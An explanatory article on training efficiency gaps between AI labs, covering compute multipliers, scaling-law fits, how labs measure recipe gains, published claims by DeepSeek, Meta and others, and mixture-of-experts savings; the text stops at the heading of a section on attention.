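# Training efficiency gaps between AI labs: measuring how architecture, training dynamics and data add up to a compute multiplier

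## What a training efficiency gap is

Two AI developers can spend the same computing power on training and end up with models of different quality. This difference is called a training efficiency gap. Researchers usually state it as a compute multiplier, the factor by which the less efficient developer would have to increase its training compute to match the other. A multiplier of 2 means it would need twice as much. The models discussed here are large language models, which are networks with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. They learn by predicting the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word.

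The best-known figure for such a gap is fourfold. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, gave it in an interview with the Chinese outlet Waves, published on 17 July 2024 (Yu's *Unveiling DeepSeek*, 2024). The interviewer asked why DeepSeek was redesigning the structure of its models when most Chinese companies copied Llama, Meta's open model family. Liang answered that Llama's structure was already about two generations behind the foreign frontier, and the interviewer asked where that lag came from. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang replied that China's best work might have a twofold gap in "model structure and training dynamics" and that there might be another twofold gap in data efficiency, which together came to "four times more computing power".

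The Chinese text in Waves (暗涌) puts 可能 ("might") before both factors and compares the best level inside China with the best level abroad. Liang was therefore not comparing DeepSeek with OpenAI, or the average Chinese lab with the average American one. The China Academy's *Interview with Deepseek Founder* (2025) translates the first "might" as "likely" and omits the second. Liang does not explain in any version how he arrived at the numbers, what measure the two sides were supposed to match on, at what scale of training, or how far off he might be. As the head of a lab that trains such models, he is in a good position to estimate the gap, but two factors of exactly two look like rounded guesses.

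Liang also gave a single factor for structure and training dynamics together, with no separate number for either. Later discussion often refines his claim into three parts: architecture (what the model computes for each token, and with which parameters), training dynamics (how training updates those parameters, including the optimiser, learning rate, batch size and numerical precision) and data. A separate question is whether two twofold gaps multiply to a fourfold one.

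### Compute, loss and the scaling curve

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The usual way to estimate it goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a study from OpenAI. When a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a pass through a model with N parameters costs about 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice as much again. That makes 6N per token, and for D tokens of training text:

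$$C \approx 6ND$$

The rule ignores some work, mainly comparing tokens with one another across a long context, which was a small share of the total in the models Kaplan and colleagues studied. In a model that routes each token to a few specialised parts, N counts only the parameters active for that token. This rough rule is still in everyday use, for instance in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Liang could use it to turn a data gap into a compute gap because training a model of the same size on twice as many tokens takes twice as many operations.

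The usual measure of a model's quality during training is its loss. For each token in a test text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over the text and measured in nats. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% on the right token. Lower is better, but the loss can't reach zero because even an ideal reader couldn't fully predict the text.

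Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, accordingly split the loss in two. The irreducible loss is the floor set by the unpredictability of the data. The reducible loss is everything above the floor, the part that more parameters, data or compute could still remove. Henighan and colleagues could fit a floor for images and video, but had no meaningful estimate of one for language. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind and fitted this formula to their losses:

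$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the floor. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on only D tokens. A lab with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text, and if it makes the best choice at every budget, both penalties shrink at the same rate. The formula then collapses into one curve, with a constant K that sums up the two penalties:

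$$L(C) = E + K\,C^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

This is a scaling curve, and it applies to one architecture, one training recipe and one source of data. A better recipe has a lower curve.

### The multiplier as a horizontal distance

Suppose two labs each have such a curve, with compute on the horizontal axis and loss on the vertical axis. The gap between the curves can be measured vertically, as the difference in loss at a given compute budget, or horizontally, by comparing how much compute each lab needs to reach a given loss. The ratio of those two amounts of compute is the compute multiplier, which corresponds to the horizontal distance between the curves when the compute axis is logarithmic. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) draws the same distinction for capability test scores, between needing less compute for a fixed capability and getting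 more capability from fixed compute.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the horizontal version, in which one method is two times better than another if it achieves the same result with half the compute. Effective compute builds on this idea. It is the actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained over a stated baseline. A lab that trains with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and is four times as efficient as the baseline has an effective compute of 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The lab still performs only 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and the effective compute figure is meaningless without a stated baseline.

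A multiplier also needs a stated level of loss or compute, which Liang's fourfold figure lacks. A single number can describe the horizontal distance between two curves if they share the same floor and exponent, but if the exponents differ, the ratio changes with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the gains over an older type of network, the LSTM, were only about 7.9-fold at the loss a modern transformer reaches with 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, and that the size of such gains depends strongly on scale.

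How large is a twofold gap in terms of loss? The constants of Hoffmann and colleagues would give an answer, but their published fit had a fault. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points by reading positions and colours off a chart in the paper, fitted the formula again, and got noticeably different constants. The original optimiser had stopped too early, as the DeepMind side later confirmed, and rounding in the published numbers made things worse. The new constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The exponent of the scaling curve is then

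$$\gamma = \frac{0.3478 \times 0.3658}{0.3478 + 0.3658} \approx 0.178$$

Half the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 2<sup>0.178</sup>, or about 1.13. A lab with a twofold disadvantage therefore has a reducible loss about 13% higher. Where the better lab's reducible loss is 0.3 nats, the difference is about 0.04 nats. On this curve a reducible loss of 0.3 belongs to a fairly small run, of about 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. At 5.76 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the budget that Hoffmann and colleagues used for their largest comparison, the reducible loss is down to about 0.16, and the same twofold gap is worth only 0.02 nats, or about 1% of the total loss. Other multipliers follow from the same arithmetic:

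| Compute multiplier | Increase in reducible loss | In nats, at 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | In nats, at 5.76 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3% | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 28% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 51% | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Large multipliers thus correspond to small differences in loss, so small errors in loss cause large errors in the multiplier. At the larger of the two budgets, an error of 0.01 nats looks like a 1.4-fold difference in compute, and Besiroglu and colleagues could read a single point off the chart only to about that precision. Loss also depends on the choice of text. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that the constants in their formulas depend on the vocabulary and tokenization, so losses published by different labs can't be compared directly.

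The table doesn't depend much on the re-fit. With the original constants, the exponent is about 0.155, and a twofold gap at the larger budget comes to roughly 0.025 nats instead of 0.02. The formula itself is less certain. It remains the common choice, but *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different one that had about half the error on one set of training runs, within the range of the fit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats any such curve as a local empirical model, since the slope can vary with experimental conditions. The numbers above are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates for present-day models.

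A difference of 0.02 nats raises the typical probability on the right token by only about 2%, but a gap of about that size can matter in use, as two DeepMind models suggest. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues then used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. By the re-fitted formula, Gopher's loss should be about 0.026 nats higher than Chinchilla's, and a well-balanced run could have reached Gopher's loss with about half the compute. (Ho and colleagues estimate that this kind of rebalancing gives a twofold to fourfold saving, depending on scale.) Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test of knowledge, an improvement of more than 7% on Gopher.

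Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, described the same idea in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay arguing for limits on chip exports to China. He described training as a curve of capability against spending, and innovations as shifts of that curve. In his example, a model that costs 10 million dollars solves 40% of a set of coding tasks, and one that costs 100 million solves 60%. A twofold compute multiplier lowers the cost of the 40% model to 5 million dollars. On this made-up curve, the same innovation would raise the score by about 6 percentage points at the same spending. Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers, often small ones of about 1.2, sometimes medium ones of about 2, and once in a while a very large one of about 10. He gave no examples or measurements, so these figures rest on his word, though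 he is in a position to know. By his figures, Liang's claim of a fourfold gap looks ordinary, since two medium multipliers or about eight small ones would produce it, if such gains multiply.

### Four things called efficiency

Amodei's multipliers are in dollars, and he counted new generations of chips and better ways of running a model on them as shifting the curve. A multiplier in FLOP excludes both. Four such measures are in common use, and mixing them up causes much of the confusion in public arguments about efficient labs.

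Training compute is the count of operations, as above. Chip hours are what a lab actually uses up, and they also depend on the hardware:

$$\text{chip hours} = \frac{C}{\text{peak operations per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600}$$

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that the training run achieves. On chips with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, a run the size of Chinchilla's, 5.76 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, takes 400,000 chip hours at 40% utilisation and 800,000 at 20%. Two labs with these figures would have no gap in training compute but a twofold gap in chip hours. Liang's word, 算力, means computing power in general and could mean either, but the causes he listed (structure, training dynamics, data) suggest he meant training compute.

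The dollar cost of training is chip hours times the price per hour, so a lab that pays little for each chip hour can look efficient on this measure even with a mediocre training recipe.

The cost of running a finished model is separate from the cost of training it and recurs with every use. DeepSeek's early fame rested largely on low running costs. Its V2 model cost users 1 yuan per million tokens, which Waves put at about a seventh of the cost of Llama 3 70B and a seventieth of GPT-4 Turbo. Part of the saving came from a redesigned attention mechanism (the component with which a model relates tokens to one another) that cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of the usual design. A low price for running a model is not evidence that it was cheap to train. The editor's note to the China Academy's translation mentions an API price at a thirtieth of OpenAI's in one sentence and a model built for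 6 million dollars in the next.

Labs deliberately trade training efficiency for efficiency in use. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) calculates which model reaches a given quality with the least total compute for training and use combined. With heavy use, that is a smaller model trained on more tokens. With the re-fitted constants, a model half the optimal size for Chinchilla's training budget needs about 2.5 times the tokens to reach the same loss. Training it takes 26% more compute, but each token it later produces takes about half as much. A comparison of training compute alone would show a multiplier of 1.26 against a lab that made this choice, even though the choice was sensible.

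The multiplier compares the compute used in single training runs, normally the final run that produced a released model. A lab's total compute is far larger because it includes experiments, failed runs and unreleased models. The $6 million figure for DeepSeek's V3 model covers only the final run. Amodei accepted that figure at face value but objected to comparing it with American companies' entire research budgets. He cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion. A lab can also spend heavily on experiments that make its final run cheaper.

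Ratios of total compute between companies measure a gap in quantity, not efficiency. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Liang called this kind of gap the biggest one in 2026, according to Zhang in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. A tenfold shortage of chips is a separate handicap from a twofold loss in efficiency, but it can make the efficiency loss worse, because a lab with less compute has a harder time running the experiments that turn up new multipliers.

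## Measuring a compute multiplier inside a lab

Labs usually find new multipliers with a scaling ladder, a series of training runs of increasing size. They fit a curve to these runs to predict the results of a larger one. To measure a multiplier, a lab runs the ladder twice, once with its old recipe and once with the new one, and compares the curves.

### The procedure

The lab first freezes a baseline recipe: the architecture, the optimiser, the data mixture, the tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the rule that sets model size and token count for each compute budget. If the baseline keeps improving, multipliers measured in March and June have different baselines and can't be compared.

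Next the lab chooses a metric. Most use loss on a fixed held-out text that neither recipe trains on, because it improves smoothly even in tiny models, whereas benchmark accuracy often doesn't. In *About Delphi*, the open-source group Marin's account of its own ladder, accuracy stays near chance below about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, even while the models' probabilities for the right answers improve smoothly.

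Loss is an imperfect measure of ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) treats equal loss as equal ability only when the training data stay the same, so a lab testing a new data mixture also needs benchmark scores. Even on fixed data, loss and benchmark scores can rank recipes slightly differently. In *ArchSpace* (2026), which rebuilds published model designs, every pretraining run ended within 1% of the lowest loss, but the recipe with the lowest loss didn't have the highest task score. A lab should therefore choose its measure before it sees any results, or it may pick the one that favors the new recipe.

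The lab then trains both recipes at four or five compute budgets, preferably far apart. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually complete example. The team compared ordinary language models, which write from left to right, with diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens in a flexible order. At each of five budgets from 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, they trained seven to ten model sizes, gave the smaller models more tokens, and fitted a parabola to the losses. The lowest point of the parabola is the best loss achievable at that budget. Without this step, a recipe can look bad only because the chosen model size suited the other recipe.

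Tuning hyperparameters takes the most work. These are settings such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and the batch size (how much text goes into one update). The lab has to tune them separately for each recipe at each model size, putting the same effort into each recipe. Lourie and colleagues tried random settings on models of 4 to 34 million parameters. With 4 settings per size they saw no scaling curve, and with 16 the noise was still too large for a reliable fit. With 64 the curve was clear but predicted larger models poorly, and it wasn't accurate until they tried 256. They also found that letting the learning rate decay before measuring the loss cut the squared error of their predictions by 98%.

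Settings that work well at one model size can work badly at another. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that loss no longer fell steadily with size when larger models reused the weight decay (a setting that pulls parameters towards zero) that was best for a model of 150 million parameters. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fits a separate recipe for every architecture to avoid this problem in its comparisons.

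After fitting both curves, the lab calculates the ratio of the compute each needs to reach a chosen loss. Both compute values should fall within the range of budgets the lab actually ran. Wang and colleagues used the best loss of their standard diffusion model at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. The curve for ordinary models reaches that loss at about 7.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, inside the measured range, which gives a multiplier of 12.8. Starting from the ordinary models' loss at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, the same curves give a ratio of about 11, but this requires extending the diffusion curve to ten times the compute of its largest run.

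Finally, the lab extrapolates to a larger budget, records the loss it expects, and trains a model at that budget. This requires at least one run of the new recipe, but a single run doesn't test the baseline's curve. Extrapolation can be very accurate. Marin forecast the final loss of a 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP run to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than the run. On the re-fitted curve in the previous section, a 0.2% error in loss corresponds to about 11% in compute.

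The floor is the least reliable part of the curve. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to independent sets of small runs, their estimates of the floor varied widely. They also compared two placements for a network's normalisation layers, which keep its internal values in a stable range. One design appeared to overtake the other at large scale when the fit gave each its own floor, but never when they shared one.

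### A worked ladder with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. The two curves share a floor of 1.82 nats. The baseline's exponent is 0.178, the same as the re-fitted curve's, and the new recipe's is 0.171. Each model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla. The lab fits its curves to the first four rows and keeps the last row for confirmation.

| Compute per run (FLOP) | Parameters | Baseline loss | New recipe's loss | Compute with which the new recipe matches the baseline | Multiplier | Multiplier if the gap is off by 0.01 nats |
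|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>18</sup> | 0.09 billion | 3.481 | 3.295 | 5.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 2.0 | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| 10<sup>19</sup> | 0.29 billion | 2.923 | 2.814 | 5.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 1.8 | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 0.9 billion | 2.552 | 2.490 | 6.0 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 1.7 | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 2.9 billion | 2.306 | 2.272 | 6.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 1.5 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
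| 10<sup>22</sup> | 9 billion | 2.142 | 2.124 | 7.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.7 |

The multiplier follows from the two losses at the same budget, the floor E and the new recipe's exponent:

$$M = \left(\frac{L_{\text{base}} - E}{L_{\text{new}} - E}\right)^{1/\gamma_{\text{new}}}$$

In the last row, the reducible losses are 0.322 and 0.304 nats. Their ratio is about 1.059, and raising it to the power 1/0.171, or about 5.8, gives a multiplier of 1.4. An error of 0.01 nats moves the multiplier by less than 4% on the bottom rung, but at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP it leaves the lab unsure whether its gain is 1.2-fold or 1.7-fold.

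The exponents differ by only about 4%, but over four powers of ten in compute that reduces the gain from 2 to 1.4. A lab that had stopped at the bottom rung and assumed a constant twofold gain would have expected a loss of 2.105 at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP instead of 2.124. Repeating the confirming run with different random starting points, as Marin did for its larger models, can help show whether it is precise enough to distinguish these predictions, which differ by 0.019 nats. If the decline continued at the same rate, the gain would vanish at about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but that is nearly four powers of ten beyond the largest run, too far to count as a forecast.

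If the lab tries 256, 64, 16 and 4 settings on the four lower rungs, tuning each recipe takes 6.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, about two thirds of the compute for one confirming run. The number of settings falls as the models grow because larger models are easier to tune.

### How the measurement goes wrong

A gain that shrinks with scale may be real, or it may come from an untuned baseline. Small models are the most sensitive to their settings. In the tests by Lourie and colleagues, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Poor tuning therefore tends to raise the baseline's loss most at the smallest scales. In the invented ladder, a wider search over settings that lowered the baseline's loss at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP by 0.1 nats would cut the multiplier there from 2.0 to 1.4, and most of the decline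 with scale would disappear.

A team can easily undertune its baseline, since it may spend weeks adjusting its new idea and take the baseline's settings from an old file. Signs of this are that the baseline's best setting lies at the edge of the range searched, or that extra trials keep improving the baseline but not the new recipe. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that the gains claimed for new optimisers shrank after proper tuning.

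Only measurements at several model sizes can show whether a compute multiplier holds across scales. The top row of the table, taken alone, is a clean result of 2.0 with a small error, but the multiplier's trend can't be determined from that row. In *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026), the multiplier held, at least over the range tested. It stayed between 1.13 and 1.29 over four scales with no trend, and the two architectures' fitted exponents agreed to three digits.

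Different tokenisers make losses per token incomparable, because a tokeniser that cuts text into longer pieces leaves the model with fewer but harder predictions. The remedy is to convert the loss into bits per byte of text:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{loss in nats per token}}{\text{bytes per token} \times \ln 2}$$

Suppose one model has a loss of 2.14 nats per token and averages 4 bytes per token, while another has a loss of 2.30 nats and averages 4.4 bytes (again invented numbers). The second model has a higher loss per token but a lower loss per byte, at 0.754 bits against 0.772. A ranking that flips after conversion to bits per byte is the sign of this fault.

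The conversion corrects only the units. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) studies a short extra training phase before the main one and finds small gains, in some settings smaller than in earlier work. It lists differences in tokeniser, architecture, dataset and metric as possible reasons.

The held-out text can also resemble one side's training data. A model trained mostly on textbooks will do well on a test text of textbooks, and the multiplier will drop when the lab switches to news or code. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) shows how much the text matters by fitting curves for web text and for a more heavily filtered version of it. The loss floor falls from 1.84 to 1.69 nats because the filtered text is easier to predict. On the re-fitted curve, lowering the loss by the same 0.15 nats takes about ten times the compute, from 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> to 1.5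 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models to track how the gaps between test texts change with scale. Because these gaps can change, a bias measured on small models may not carry over to large ones. Using several texts from different sources is safer than using one, especially if some were written after both datasets were complete.

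Benchmark questions in the training set raise the score without making the model better at anything else. This contamination shows up as accuracy far above that of other models with the same loss, or as a drop in accuracy on new questions of the same kind. A compute multiplier measured on a contaminated benchmark can be almost any size, because memorising a few thousand answers may raise the score more than training with a hundred times the compute.

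When a benchmark is near its ceiling, the horizontal distance between two curves can't be read reliably, because a small error in the score becomes a large error in compute. Suppose the score follows an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of compute and, at a score of 60%, rises at a rate of 36 percentage points per tenfold increase. An error of one point in the score then changes the compute estimate by a factor of about 1.07. At 97%, the score rises at only about 4 points per tenfold increase, and the same error changes the estimate by a factor of 1.7.

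The scoring method can also create an apparent gap. Wang and colleagues first scored their standard diffusion model with an upper bound on its loss, an approximation that earlier studies had used, and got a multiplier of 17.8. When they rescored the same trained models with an exact likelihood for the order in which a diffusion model actually fills in tokens, the multiplier fell to 12.8, so more than a quarter of the apparent gap came from the scoring method rather than from training.

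### A rival whose curve is hidden

All of this assumes that a lab can run both recipes. It usually can't run a competitor's recipe, because the competitor keeps its data, settings and training losses private.

The lab can rebuild whatever the rival has published and train it at several small sizes. *ArchSpace* does this with two open designs, Qwen3.5 and OLMo3, using the same data and token counts for both. This lets the lab measure how the rival's architecture performs on the lab's own data, with a measurable error. The comparison leaves out anything the rival didn't publish, as well as any advantage the rival gets from better data, since both designs are trained on the same data.

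Tuning is a problem here too. *ArchSpace* tunes the learning rate and batch size for Qwen3.5 and reuses them for OLMo3, so a direct ratio between the two would probably make Qwen3.5 look better than it should. The paper's small runs also stopped at about 10 tokens per parameter, while its full Qwen3.5 run went to about 130, and the fitted curve predicted losses about 1% too high. At 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP on the invented ladder, 1% of the loss corresponds to a factor of about 1.3 in compute. The error would cancel out if it affected both designs equally, but nobody can assume that for a recipe they know only from a paper.

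Some developers disclose enough for another lab to copy their training recipe faithfully. Marin, for example, publishes its recipe code, its trained models and the means to reproduce its data mixture from public sources. A lab can train models with the entire recipe, including the data, and compare the measured scaling curve with its own. It can also score the released models on its own held-out text without training anything. *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) found that when a developer has released only one suitable model, a curve from a different model family is sometimes enough to estimate the rest of the developer's scaling curve.

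The result is a multiplier against an open recipe, and the secretive rivals may be well ahead of that recipe. The recipe could still serve as a common reference. If two closed labs each published a multiplier against it, using the same metric and scale, outsiders could divide one by the other to compare the labs.

Of these methods, only comparing final scores per unit of compute captures a rival's secrets, since they all contribute to the finished model. But it can't separate their effects from one another. The score also reflects post-training, any training on other models' outputs, and how hard the developer worked on that test. The rival's compute is often an outsider's estimate, and if it is off by a factor of two, so is the multiplier. Each company supplies only one or two data points, so the slope of score against compute has to come from elsewhere, such as regressions over many public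 models.

Liang compared Chinese labs with foreign labs that kept their best recipes secret, so his fourfold figure can't come from a full two-sided ladder. It is presumably based on some mix of these methods and what he had heard from people in the field.

### Multipliers that labs have published

A lab that compares its new recipe with its own previous one doesn't have this problem. But it has a strong incentive to publish a large multiplier, and outsiders seldom see the training runs used to calculate it.

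Meta made a claim of this kind when it released its Muse Spark model on 8 April 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Meta rebuilt its pretraining over nine months, changing the architecture, optimisation and data curation. Meta then fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and compared the training FLOP needed to reach a specific level of performance. By this measure, the new recipe could match Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's previous model, with "over an order of magnitude less compute".

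Meta disclosed the general method, the baseline, the unit and the three kinds of change, but not enough for outsiders to repeat the measurement. The text of the post doesn't give the number or sizes of the small models, the level of performance, the test used to measure it, the FLOP on either side of the comparison or a margin of error. It also doesn't say whether Meta retrained and retuned the Maverick recipe at small scale or used the finished Maverick as a single point to match. DeepLearning.AI's article *Life After Llama* lists Muse Spark's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

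The most important of these omissions are how Meta measured performance and at what scale. Meta changed its data, so equal loss would not guarantee equal ability. If it compared benchmark scores instead, choosing data with those benchmarks in mind could account for part of the gain. A tenfold gain among small models could also be much smaller, or larger, at the size of a released model.

The baseline was also weak. Maverick scored 18 points on the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis when it came out in April 2025, according to The Decoder. Three or four of what Amodei calls medium-sized gains, about twofold each, would reach a factor of ten if they multiplied. A developer that had fallen behind could get several of them by adopting what others already did. The claim is therefore plausible, but it is mostly evidence of how far behind Meta was.

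Meta added that Muse Spark is significantly more efficient than the leading base models available for comparison (models that have only been through pretraining), without naming those models or giving the ratios. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, notes that Muse Spark trailed the open models DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 on most benchmarks. Meta's claim could still be true, because a more efficient recipe can produce a weaker model if the developer uses less compute or does worse in the later stages of training. Outsiders can't settle the question without knowing how much compute went into Muse Spark.

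A list kept by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka includes a later release, Muse Spark Open, dated 15 October 2026, with 42 billion active parameters out of 816 billion. It isn't clear that this is the model Meta measured in April. If it is, training took about 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per token, but we would still need the number of tokens Meta used to calculate the total training compute.

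*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) discloses much more. It compares the ordinary transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, with two alternatives. For each design, it reports the best model size, the best token count and the predicted loss at several compute budgets, with confidence intervals for the losses and for the improvement over the transformer. It also projects how many tokens each design would need to reach a loss of 2.474, the lowest in any of its training runs. Readers can use these figures to work out a compute multiplier at a chosen loss and see how uncertain it is. The comparison covers only architecture, though, which is one of the three changes that Meta combined into a single number.

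## Estimating the part due to architecture

Nearly all large language models are stacks of similar layers, and each layer has two main parts. Attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Labs have redesigned both parts and the connections that carry results from one layer to the next. Mixture-of-experts, the change to the feed-forward network, has by far the largest measured effect on training compute.

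### Mixture-of-experts

In a "dense" model, every token passes through every parameter. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network in most layers with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a small router scores the experts, and the layer runs only the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Many designs also have a shared expert that processes every token. Training compute depends on the active parameters, meaning those used for each token, so a lab can increase total parameters by adding experts and keep compute per token almost the same.

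Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, measured the saving at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. They call it efficiency leverage and define it as the compute a dense model needs divided by the compute a mixture-of-experts model needs to reach the same loss:

$$EL = \frac{C_{\text{dense}}}{C_{\text{MoE}}}$$

This is a compute multiplier with a dense model as the baseline. The team trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. It first searched for the best learning rate and batch size for each kind of model, since mixture-of-experts models do better with much larger batches and slightly lower learning rates. Then it changed one design choice at a time while holding compute per token fixed. Most of these runs had training budgets between 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP.

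The most important choice was the activation ratio A, the share of experts that process each token. Lowering this ratio always reduced the loss, down to the lowest ratio the team tried, 0.8%. The second most important was granularity G, twice the width of the model divided by the width of an expert, so a high value means many small experts. Loss was lowest at a granularity of about 12, but the best value was lower when the router spread tokens unevenly. Other choices mattered little. One shared expert was usually enough, and moving compute between attention and the experts made almost no difference over a wide range.

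The fitted law combines the activation ratio, the granularity and the compute budget C:

$$EL = \hat{A}^{\,a + d\log C + \beta \log G + \gamma(\log G)^2}$$

With the published constants, Â is almost exactly A + 0.0163. The others are a = 1.23, d = −0.0761, β = −0.117 and γ = 0.0167. The paper doesn't give the bases of the logarithms, but base 10 for C and base 2 for G reproduce its results. For an activation ratio of 3.1%, a granularity of 12 and a budget of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, Â is 0.047. Compute contributes 1.23 − 0.0761 × 22 = −0.444 to the exponent and granularity contributes −0.205, which makes −0.649 in total:

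$$0.0473^{-0.649} \approx 7.2$$

This matches the paper's claim of a more than sevenfold gain. At 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP the same design has a multiplier of only about 4.6, so a lab with a larger compute budget gains more from it. But 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP is about 30 times the largest budget in the main comparisons, so the sevenfold figure is an extrapolation.

### Checking the sevenfold saving

Tian and colleagues tested the prediction by training two models on the same trillion tokens. One was a dense model with 6.11 billion parameters. The other, Ling-mini-beta, had 17.5 billion parameters but activated only 0.855 billion for each token, because each token used 12 of 384 experts plus one shared expert. By the 6ND rule, the dense run took 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and the Ling-mini-beta run took 5.1 × 10<sup>21</sup>, a ratio of 7.15.

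That is the ratio of active parameters, and it leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another in attention. Mixture-of-experts doesn't reduce this work. By the formula in the paper's appendix, these comparisons make up about 48% of Ling-mini-beta's operations and 25% of the dense model's at the 8,000-token context both models support. If we count them and leave out the vocabulary layers, as the paper does, the ratio falls to 5.4. If the software skips the half of the comparisons that a left-to-right model never uses, the ratio is 6.2.

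The two models didn't reach quite the same loss either. The paper's introduction says that Ling-mini-beta's final loss was lower than the dense model's, but its description of the training says that Ling-mini-beta came within about 0.01 nats of the dense model and could "nearly match" it. A dense model with 5.3 billion parameters would also have ended 0.01 nats higher, according to the formula re-fitted by Besiroglu and colleagues. Comparing Ling-mini-beta with that smaller model lowers the saving by another 14%, to between 4.7 and 5.3.

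Ling-mini-beta scored slightly higher on benchmarks, averaging 45.5 against the other model's 44.0. It was 16 points ahead on HumanEval-Plus, a coding test, and 12 points behind on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. With only one run of each model, a fair estimate of the saving is roughly fivefold to sixfold, which is still larger than Liang's entire fourfold gap.

But it is a saving over a dense model, and most challengers no longer train dense models. What matters between two labs is how their mixture-of-experts designs differ. The law can give a rough idea if we apply it to several designs at the same budget:

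| Design | Experts used per token | Activation ratio | Granularity | Predicted saving over a dense model at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse design from the Ant Group study | 5 of 65 | 7.7% | 2 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7 of 257 | 2.7% | 4 | 6.8 |
| Ling-mini-beta | 13 of 385 | 3.4% | 10.7 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 of 385 | 1.8% | 4.7 | 8.1 |

The expert counts and sizes for DeepSeek come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's two preview models. The last column is a calculation from the Ant Group law, and DeepSeek trained both models with far more than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The three recent designs are within about 20% of one another, while the coarse one is about twofold behind them. Two labs could therefore have a twofold gap just because one of them chose the number and size of its experts badly. That is as large as the gap Liang gave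 for structure and training dynamics together, but it is easy to close once somebody publishes better settings.

### Attention and the cost of long texts

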